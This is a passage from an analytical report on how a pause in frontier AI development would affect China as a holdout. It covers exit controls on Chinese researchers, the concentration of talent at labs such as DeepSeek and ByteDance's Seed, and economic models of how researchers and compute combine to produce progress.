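China's immigration authority says the new travel rules won't restrict normal travel, according to the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). Taking a job in California does not in itself break an export rule. But the travel rules are broadly worded, and Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies them only once there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

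Beijing stopped the founders and technology of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving its control even after the company moved to Singapore. The founders set Manus up in China in 2022. In the summer of 2025 they turned it into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, and in December Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese planning agency summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. It then barred both men from leaving the country without bringing formal charges, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*, citing the Financial Times. China blocked the sale in April. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that by August Meta was unwinding the deal and Manus was returning to independence.

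Exit controls may also discourage researchers abroad from returning to China. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done "a very good job" of bringing AI talent back, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". A researcher with a house, a spouse's career or children at school in California would have to consider the risk of being unable to return there. Younger researchers who want an international career might leave China earlier, before they become important enough for officials to notice.

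### What a pause would do to the flow

A pause would remove one of the main reasons to work at an American laboratory, which is the chance to do frontier research. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago people had to go to the United States to do the best AI research, but that by 2025 China offered plenty of chances to work at the forefront. During a full pause, only China would offer that work, and some ambitious researchers would move for that reason alone.

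Others might have little choice but to leave. A foreigner on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change visa status or leave the country. If a pause led to layoffs, many Chinese researchers would be looking for work at the same time, when every frontier laboratory had stopped its main projects. Chinese recruiters already treat layoffs as an opportunity, and they would have much more to offer than they did in April.

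A pause would not necessarily cause researchers to leave the laboratories. Companies would still run their existing models, and safety research would create work for many of the same people. A company that expected to resume training within a year or two would try hard to keep its team together. Many of the researchers have also settled in the United States, and most of those in the 2019 sample stayed through six difficult years.

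Under the agreement, pausing governments could forbid their citizens and residents from doing frontier work for the holdout. Since October 2022, the United States has similarly required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. Such a rule would deter people who want to keep an American passport or green card, but it would do little to stop a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa who had already decided to go home for good.

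Pausing countries might try to slow China down by offering its best researchers high salaries and easy visas, but Beijing could use its exit controls to stop them from leaving.

### How much a wave of returns would add

Even a large wave of returns would add little to the number of researchers in China. The United States had about 8,800 NeurIPS authors in 2025. In 2022, 38% of top researchers at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, according to the MacroPolo figure that KrASIA quotes. Adding the four-point rise from the Carnegie study gives 42%, or about 3,700 people, though this is approximate because the two studies used different samples. The Economist's sample gives 35%, or about 3,100.

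China's pool is about 10,400 people, so returns would enlarge it as follows:

| Share of Chinese-origin researchers in the US who move | People, at 42% | Growth of China's pool, at 42% | Growth of China's pool, at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| One third | 1,230 | 12% | 10% |
| All | 3,700 | 36% | 30% |

If 10% of the Chinese-origin researchers in America moved to China in the first year of a pause, that would be about six times the average yearly rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up. China's pool grew by about 2,600 people a year between 2022 and 2025, partly because the conference grew. Even if a third of the Chinese-origin researchers in America moved, they would add only about half that yearly gain.

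### Why know-how may matter more than numbers

Returnees could probably contribute more than their headcount suggests. Somebody who has helped train a frontier model knows which methods worked at full size and which the laboratory tried and dropped. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has ten plausible ways to improve its training, only one of them works at scale, and each takes a month to test. The laboratory would need five or six months on average to find the right one by testing them one at a time. A recruit who knew the answer could save most of that time and the computing power for the failed tests.

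Knowledge of this kind spreads easily inside a company, so the first person to bring it matters far more than the tenth. A single senior researcher from the right team could be worth more to a Chinese laboratory than several hundred recent graduates. Few people have such knowledge. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15%, or about 70 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. When Meta set up its "superintelligence lab" in 2025, half of its researchers came from China, according to a leaked list.

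Returnees have also tended to take influential jobs. Of the ten who went to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.

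The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers have never held a position outside China. Returnees such as Yang probably speed up Chinese laboratories without being essential to them.

Returnees' knowledge of existing models would help most during the catch-up phase, because they could steer a Chinese laboratory away from mistakes that American ones had already made. In the solo phase, they would still have good judgement about which experiments to run, but they would no longer know the results in advance, because their old laboratories would never have trained a stronger model.

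## How far top talent is concentrated in a few laboratories

China has roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors, but probably only a few hundred people there could lead a frontier-scale training run. York, a Chinese headhunter, thinks about 200 people can lead large-scale pre-training, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 智能涌现 feature on China's market for AI researchers. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. A member of ByteDance's personnel staff said the company's list had a few hundred names when it began hunting for core researchers in 2024.

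Pay gives a rough check on these numbers. Another headhunter said that each large company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a third recruiter as saying that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy spending on pre-training. Multiplying the two figures gives 120 to 240 people. But high pay is an imperfect sign of this skill, and recruiters have an interest in making talent look scarce.

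### Why so few people can lead a large run

Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for a training lead's knowledge of how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training methods to use and which small tricks matter. Learning this on the job is expensive because a full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million), 智能涌现 reports. Few companies can afford this, and a company that makes two large training runs a year can let only a handful of people lead one.

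Experience in neighbouring fields may not be enough to lead a model team. Zhu Wenjia, who led ByteDance's model team, Seed, had long engineering experience in search, recommendations and advertising but had not trained a large language model before. In February 2025 ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, the former Google researcher, in charge of Seed's basic research. Several technical leaders who had reported to Zhu moved to Wu, who reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). Chinese commentators now see this as proof that a model team needs a leader who has built models, though it is one case judged in hindsight.

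The few hundred leads depend on many more engineers, data specialists and junior researchers to build models, and some of these people will learn to lead runs themselves. China's large pool of graduates therefore affects how quickly it can replace or add leads, but the number of large runs limits how many people get practice leading them.

### DeepSeek's core team

DeepSeek is the best-documented Chinese laboratory because it publishes long author lists. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined the authors of five of its papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered 356 authors across seven papers.

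| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Whole career at Chinese institutions | 55.2% (111 of 201) | 53.5% (145 of 271) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 people | 80 people |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

The percentages leave out authors whose affiliations are unknown.

Only 31 people, about 9% of the total, appear on all seven papers, and Johnston and Zegart call them the Key Team. The pattern fits a small, lasting core with a growing group of colleagues around it. Only 10 of the 31 have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, compared with more than half of all the authors. DeepSeek may therefore owe more to foreign training than the figure for the whole group suggests, although 31 people is a small sample.

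The Key Team looks more stable than it is. The 31 people in the two editions should be the same, since anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five. Yet at least two people on the 2025 list have since joined competitors. Guo Daya, a core contributor to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, went to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent, according to 이's article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*. They could still appear in the later edition because DeepSeek goes on crediting people after they leave. Its V4 report marks 10 of nearly 300 research and engineering contributors as former staff, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026).

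Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them would be in China regardless of where other researchers went. It excludes, for example, someone who left Tsinghua for Stanford and stayed at Google. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers in general return.

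### What author lists and citations miss

An author list doesn't show who made the decisions. DeepSeek-V3's list includes 148 people in research and engineering, 30 who labelled data, 17 in business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. For R1, DeepSeek named 18 of 194 people as core contributors, which is closer to a list of those who mattered most but still doesn't show which of the 18 the company could not replace.

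The rise in citations is even weaker evidence of skill, because every author of a paper gets credit for all of its citations. When other researchers began citing the R1 paper, citation counts rose for everyone listed on it, including those who had contributed little. Johnston and Zegart acknowledge that this explains some of the increase.

A more serious problem is that the career data probably merge some DeepSeek authors with strangers who share their names. The 2025 edition took the data from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and many Chinese researchers have the same name once it is written in Latin letters. The edition's list of the DeepSeek authors' American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells, which are unlikely former employers for language-model researchers.

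Mistakes of this kind could also distort the citation average for the 80 authors with any US affiliation, which at 4,108 is higher than any other group's. If OpenAlex combines a young engineer in Hangzhou with an American professor of the same name, the engineer gains both a US affiliation and the professor's citations. Researchers with American training may still have stronger records, but the size of the difference is unreliable. The finding that about half of DeepSeek's authors never left China is more reliable, because false matches would mostly add foreign affiliations and so understate that share.

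### How large the teams are

ByteDance's Seed reportedly has about 2,000 staff. That figure includes infrastructure engineers and people who process data, so the number of researchers is much smaller. Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai's GLM models) and Tencent's model group don't seem to have published comparable figures.

Contributor lists make DeepSeek look similar in size to an American team. V4 has nearly 300 research and engineering contributors, and OpenAI's safety document for o1 lists 265 authors. However, companies decide whom to credit, and many OpenAI employees worked on other projects.

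American laboratories probably have more experienced people on each team than Chinese ones do. Chinese headhunters tell OpenAI researchers that they may be one of several hundred top researchers if they stay, but could run a division in China. The pitch is meant to flatter, but it matches the jobs on offer. Tencent gave Yao Shunyu, who arrived from OpenAI in December 2025, control of its language models and the computing systems behind them, according to 이, in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. An American laboratory that loses someone like Yao probably has several people who could take over, whereas a Chinese company may have hired him because it had nobody comparable.

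### Moves between Chinese laboratories

More than 100 senior AI specialists left or changed jobs at leading Chinese companies in the year to November 2026, according to a count by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, cited by ChinaTechNews. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Those who arrived by March included the heads of Seed's teams for training infrastructure and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), according to *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026).

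| Person | Earlier role | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Junyang | Technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | Founded Pragmatik Labs, which makes AI agents |
| Feng Jiashi | Led research on visual models at Seed | Heads a multimodal team at Tencent |
| Huang Qi | Led training infrastructure at Seed | Tencent |
| Yuan Yufeng | Led reinforcement learning algorithms at Seed | Tencent |
| Guo Daya | Core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 | ByteDance's Seed |
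| Liu Jing | Led post-training of Baidu's Ernie | Zhongguancun Academy |

Seed lost 70 of its 2,000 staff in a year, or 3.5%, but most of the 2,000 may not be researchers. If 500 of them were researchers or senior engineers, Seed would have lost 14% of that group. ByteDance responded to the losses by creating a separate class of shares for its AI staff, with a value tied to the AI business.

Reports differ on how often core staff leave DeepSeek. A recruiter told Tech Planet that core departures had been rare there and at Moonshot, but National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, counted at least five core members who left DeepSeek between mid-2025 and April 2026. The two sources may define "core" differently. Some reported moves are also disputed. In November, Alibaba denied that Zhou Hao, Qwen's head of post-training, had left and said it would sue the publisher of the rumour, according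 to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

During a pause, where researchers go matters more than how often they move. An engineer who leaves ByteDance for Tencent stays in China and brings knowledge of ByteDance's work to a second company. 智能涌现 gives the example of Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, who joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked on training Kimi K3 to write code, one of Zhipu's strengths. Some candidates even reveal their team's methods in job interviews.

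China loses frontier capacity when top researchers stop working on frontier models. Many who left the big companies have started businesses that build applications, and Baidu's Wu Tian joined a heavy machinery maker. They would still be in China during a pause, and good pay or government pressure might bring some of them back to frontier work.

### What losing a key person costs

The best-known evidence on losing key researchers comes from medicine and biology. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The economists compared the later work of each scientist's co-authors with that of similar researchers who had not lost a collaborator. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

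Unexpected deaths are useful because they have little to do with how well the research was going. A scientist who resigns may be leaving a project that was already failing, so a later decline might have happened anyway. The losses were greater among co-authors who worked on subjects similar to the star's, while working in the same place mattered less. This suggests the co-authors missed the star's ideas more than the daily help.

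Suppose a Chinese laboratory lost a training lead who worked closely with 30 people. If those colleagues' output fell by 5% to 8%, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.4 researchers, in addition to the lead's own work. In a team of 300, that would be noticeable but far from crippling.

Losing the person in charge could do more damage in an AI laboratory. A life scientist's co-authors usually have their own laboratories and grants, whereas a training lead decides how hundreds of people use one very expensive set of chips. A poor successor could waste months of everybody's work. But the code, data and records of past runs stay with the company, and a lead who joins another Chinese laboratory still contributes to the country's progress. The study is therefore a better guide to the effect on colleagues than to the total damage.

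Departures from Alibaba's Qwen team seem to have disrupted its leadership. Lin resigned in March 2026, just after the release of Qwen 3.5, and several core members followed him, including the heads of coding and post-training, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. Alibaba's chief executive set up a task force, which he led with two senior colleagues. Several reorganisations followed before the company named Liu Dayiheng head of Qwen's language models, according to Osawa, in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Alibaba had an internal successor but took months to settle who was in charge. It also lost several people at once, which makes this case worse than the ones Azoulay and his colleagues studied.

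### Small teams and spare teams

Small teams are easier to coordinate. Thirty people form 435 possible pairs, while 300 form 44,850, so keeping everybody informed takes far more effort in the larger group. If the person who designs an experiment can speak directly to the one who controls the chips, the team can change course in an afternoon. Some young researchers choose Moonshot or DeepSeek over larger companies for this reason.

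But a small core is also easy for competitors to target. An employee of one large Chinese technology company told 智能涌现 that the company identifies a competitor's ten most important people and tries to hire all of them. If they refuse, it encourages them to start their own companies and offers to help find investors, since that also weakens the competitor.

ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, according to one of its employees, so that if a competitor hired one team, the other could continue the work. Few other Chinese companies have enough researchers or chips to do the same.

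China as a whole is similarly protected against the loss of one company because several can build strong models. In September 2026, Xiaomi cited scores of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The three models were within 2.3 points of each other, so losing any one of the companies would have lowered China's measured capability only slightly.

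These scores are weaker evidence that each of the three teams could advance on its own. Chinese companies publish many of their methods and hire one another's staff. They may also have trained on outputs from the same American models, which would make their scores more similar whatever their separate abilities. In the solo phase, some of these laboratories might fall behind quickly, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

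### What a state-led merger would gain and lose

China's government could respond to a pause by merging the leading teams into one national laboratory. The main gain would be more efficient use of chips. Suppose three companies each have enough chips for ten large experiments a year, and four of the ten are the same at all three. Together they run 22 different experiments, four in common and six more at each company. A single laboratory with the same chips could run 30 different ones, over a third more. It could also put more chips into a final training run, if engineers could connect machines now in separate data centres.

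A national laboratory might also use less of its computing power to serve customers. Lin said in January 2026 that his team had to use a considerable share of its computing power to meet commercial demand, while American laboratories put large amounts into research on new models, according to ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI '큐원' 프로젝트 리더 하차…AI 경쟁 속 리더 공백 우려*. The government could order a national laboratory to put research first, but companies and the public would then have less access to AI services.

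The country would lose variety in its research approaches. Separate companies can back different ideas, and one may succeed with an approach the others rejected. A single research director who chose wrongly could delay the whole country's progress, with no competing model to reveal the mistake. This risk would be greatest in the solo phase.

Mergers can also drive people away. In late July 2026, Tencent combined its language and multimodal teams under Yao Shunyu. By November, Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist who had joined less than nine months earlier, had resigned, and the former head of the multimodal team was leaving too. The merger may not have caused either departure, but it left one department head where there had been two team heads. A national merger would create many more such conflicts, between companies with different software, pay and loyalties. Exit controls could keep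 unhappy researchers in China but couldn't make them work well for a new boss.

Beijing could get much of the benefit without merging the teams. It could give two or three laboratories priority for chips and require them to share the results of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Each laboratory would keep its own leaders and choose its own direction, so a bad decision or resignation at one would not stop the others. Getting competitors to share honestly would be difficult, because a company that knows which ideas fail has an advantage over rivals that don't.

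## How researchers and computing power combine to produce progress

Talented researchers need chips to test their ideas, and neither contributes much to AI progress alone. How much China would gain from more researchers or more chips during a pause depends on how well one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists study questions like this with a production function, an equation that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

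### A formula for research

Economists who model AI research often use this production function:

R = [a L^p + (1 − a) K^p]^(1/p)

- R is research input, the total effective effort that goes into improving AI methods.
- L is the number of researchers.
- K is experiment compute.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight researchers have compared with compute.
- p sets how easily one input can replace the other. It is hard to interpret directly, so economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − p).

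Doubling both inputs always doubles R, but the effect of doubling only one of them depends on s.

If s is below 1, researchers and compute are complements, and the scarcer one limits the work, as a single oven limits a bakery with five bakers. At the extreme of s = 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, so another researcher adds nothing without more chips to match.

If s is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling the number of researchers then raises R by the same percentage whether chips are plentiful or scarce. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, calls this the simplest model of production with several inputs and says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes something similar for labour and compute.

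If s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI research could plausibly be above or below 1. Researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully or by trying ideas on small models first. But some ideas may be testable only in large experiments, which more thinking can't replace.

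### An example with a tenth of the compute

Suppose the frontier laboratories together have L = 1 and K = 1, which gives R = 1. A holdout has as many researchers but a tenth of the compute, so L = 1 and K = 0.1. The tenth is an illustration, not an estimate of China's actual share. Let a = 0.5, so that both inputs have equal weight.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holdout's research input, R | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
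| Increase in R from doubling researchers | 5% | 41% | 73% |
| Increase in R from doubling compute | 83% | 41% | 21% |
| Researchers needed to match the frontier's R | No number is enough | 10 times as many | 2.8 times as many |

The arithmetic is simplest for s = 0.5, where p is −1. L^p is then 1 and K^p is 10, so the average is 5.5 and R is 1/5.5, or 0.18. Doubling the researchers lowers the average only to 5.25 and raises R to 0.19, because K^p makes up nearly all of the average. Doubling the compute instead lowers the average to 3 and raises R to 0.33. Without more compute, R could not exceed 0.2 even with unlimited researchers.

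Whether talent or compute would help this holdout more therefore depends on s. The effect of a wave of returning researchers also depends on s. If a third of the Chinese-origin researchers in the United States moved to China, China's pool of researchers would grow by about 12%. In this example, that would raise R by 1% if s is 0.5, 6% if s is 1, and 9% if s is 2.

The equal weights are also a guess. A sensible company spends more on whichever input adds more, so spending gives a rough idea of a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, doubling compute gives a gain of 59% even at s = 1, compared with 26% from doubling researchers. Doubling researchers would then be better only if s were above about 1.4.

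A more basic problem is that L treats all researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a single measure of research effort implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe. If China has only a few hundred people who can lead a large training run, adding thousands of recent graduates could raise L a lot without adding much useful research.

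### From research to progress

Research input matters for a pause only if it leads to better models. Economists usually describe this step with a second equation, in which A stands for algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A means reaching the same capability with half the training compute.

Growth in A per year = d × R^m × A^(1 − b)

The constant d sets the overall speed. The exponent m, which is 1 or less, accounts for duplicated work. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one. If m is 0.5, doubling R speeds up progress by only 41%.

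The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each improvement can be discovered only once, and the easiest tend to come first. Tadepalli lists easy gains that developers have already made, such as removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

If m and b are both 1 and R stays constant, A grows by the same amount each year. If A doubles in the first year, it needs two more years to double again and four more to double a third time. To keep doubling A every year, the laboratory would have to double R every year. A holdout that stopped adding researchers and chips would therefore keep making progress, but each doubling of A would take longer than the last.

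The return to research is m divided by b. It is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R when both grow steadily. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research input does too, because staff at frontier laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold.

Other central estimates that Tadepalli collected range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Doubling research input makes algorithms 1.8 times as efficient with a return of 0.83, and 3.7 times as efficient with a return of 1.89. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to a pause, but its range of 1.07 to 3.21 is wide, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary from 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

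The duplication exponent also affects how much a shortage of research input would slow the holdout. If both sides had constant inputs and m were 1, a holdout with an R of 0.18 would need 5.5 years to make the algorithmic progress that took the frontier laboratories one year. If m were 0.5, it would need only 2.3 years, because much of the frontier's larger effort would be duplicate work. These times are for discoveries the holdout makes itself, and it could go faster wherever it could copy.

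A model's capability depends roughly on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a laboratory with a third of its rival's training compute needs algorithms three times as efficient to keep up. Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A holdout limited to smaller runs would gain less from the same ideas.

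*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives computing power an even larger role. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. This link is an assumption based on the steady growth of both so far, and nobody has yet been able to test it against a real slowdown.

### What four laboratories' spending shows

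In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made what they call a first estimate of s for frontier AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

They inferred s from how the companies responded to price changes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more of it per researcher. If pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company would use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher at s = 0.5, but four times as much at s = 2.

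Whitfill and Wu first measured K as computing power and estimated s at 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power strong substitutes. They then measured K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated s at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values of s, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

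The results differ because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Laboratories bought much more computing power per employee as its price fell, which suggests that researchers and computing power are substitutes. But the laboratories' largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If researchers could easily have replaced large experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards researchers, so the price of experiments suggests that the two are complements.

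At s = 2.58, doubling the number of researchers would raise R by 78% for the holdout with a tenth of the compute, while doubling its compute would raise R by only 17%. At s = 0, adding researchers would not raise R and doubling compute would double it, provided the holdout trained models as large as the frontier's. Which measure of K is better depends largely on whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Josephson identifies this as a key point of dispute in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

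### Why the estimates are weak

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute got cheaper, pay rose and models grew over the same few years, so it is hard to tell which change caused the companies to buy more compute. The four companies also copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so they provide less evidence than four independent companies would.

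The figures for research compute are especially rough. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error of the same factor throughout would not affect s, but an error that changed over time would. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

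The fixed ratio weakens the result for large experiments even more. Whitfill and Wu calculated the number of experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so they get the same number every year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The finding of strong substitutes also depends on how they handled the data. When they calculated compute prices differently, s fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1. With only data from 2020 onwards, s was 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include 0.5. The estimate for large experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but the fixed ratio affected all of those checks too.

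Pay is a poor measure of what a researcher contributes. Whitfill and Wu had company accounts for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, but filled many of the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites, and their headcounts include office and product staff. If a laboratory replaces average researchers with outstanding ones at twice the salary, labour looks more expensive in the data, even though the laboratory may be getting more research for its money. Better researchers may also use more compute each, which would make pay and compute rise together even if neither could replace the other.

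The method also assumes that companies can buy as much compute as they want at the market price. Export controls prevent Chinese companies from doing that, so a Chinese laboratory with few chips per researcher may have been unable to get more. The data on DeepSeek cover only two years, far too few to estimate s for China separately.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but he took it from an existing model of AI automation. This elasticity describes how well one research task can replace another when compute is used to run AI researchers, and he says his model leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

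Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better evidence will have to come from experiments. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

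### Arguments about compute bottlenecks

Without good data, some researchers have turned to estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, reports that economists' estimates of p for labour and physical capital run from −1.2 to −0.15, equivalent to an s of 0.45 to 0.87. All these values imply that progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers a laboratory has.

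| s | Maximum R with the frontier's compute | Maximum R with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The middle column follows Davidson's calculation with equal weights, and each value in the last column is a tenth of the one in the middle column. If s is below about 0.77, a holdout with a tenth of the compute could not match the frontier's present research input, even with unlimited researchers.

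Davidson thinks the estimates from other industries are too low for AI. He finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. The industry estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how many times faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six. The sample is very small and the answers are guesses, but they support the view that a few hundred excellent researchers can matter more than thousands of average ones.

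Davidson also argues that better algorithms make experiments need less computing power, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic would reply that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, which are also growing. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an s close to zero, but weaker evidence against an s of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

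Davidson's best guess is that p lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts s between 0.83 and 1. In that range, doubling compute would raise R by 41% to 51% for the holdout with a tenth of the compute, while doubling researchers would raise it by 29% to 41%. Even on his fairly optimistic view of what researchers can do without more chips, doubling compute would help this holdout at least as much as doubling researchers.

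### Bombed universities and burned laboratories

Two historical events allow a cleaner comparison of people and equipment in other sciences. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings in Germany and Austria. Like the unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists, neither event had much to do with how well the research was going.

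Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital (buildings) reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much, and the department later recovered.

A later study, *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026), suggests that the kind of equipment matters. It examined about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America, and compared 244 heads of affected laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% less on average, and their output had not recovered 20 years later.

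The lasting damage came from losing specialised equipment and materials that scientists had made themselves. In 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think this explains Waldinger's result, since universities could replace much of what the bombs destroyed.

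Both studies show how much a loss hurt research given the mix of people and equipment the scientists had at the time, but neither measures s. A department with plenty of space and few good scientists would suffer more from losing a scientist than from losing a room, whatever the value of s. A holdout with many researchers and few chips is in the opposite position.

AI research also depends on equipment far more directly than most science did in the 1930s and 1940s. A mathematician could keep working after a bomb destroyed the department's building, but an AI researcher can't test a training method without chips. Universities could also rebuild after the war, whereas a chip shortage under export controls could last for the whole pause. An American laboratory that loses chips can order replacements, because for it they are ordinary commercial equipment. If a Chinese laboratory can't buy the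 best chips at any price, losing them would be more like losing the strains at Santa Cruz.

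## Which input Chinese laboratories are short of today

Chinese laboratories are shorter of computing power than of researchers. China probably has more top-tier researchers than the United States, but only about a seventh as much AI computing power, and much of that goes to serving customers. A laboratory with few chips might also lack people who could make good use of more, so the low total alone doesn't show that computing power is the binding constraint. Evidence from laboratory heads, surveyed researchers and company spending differs on which shortage matters more.

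### The compute deficit

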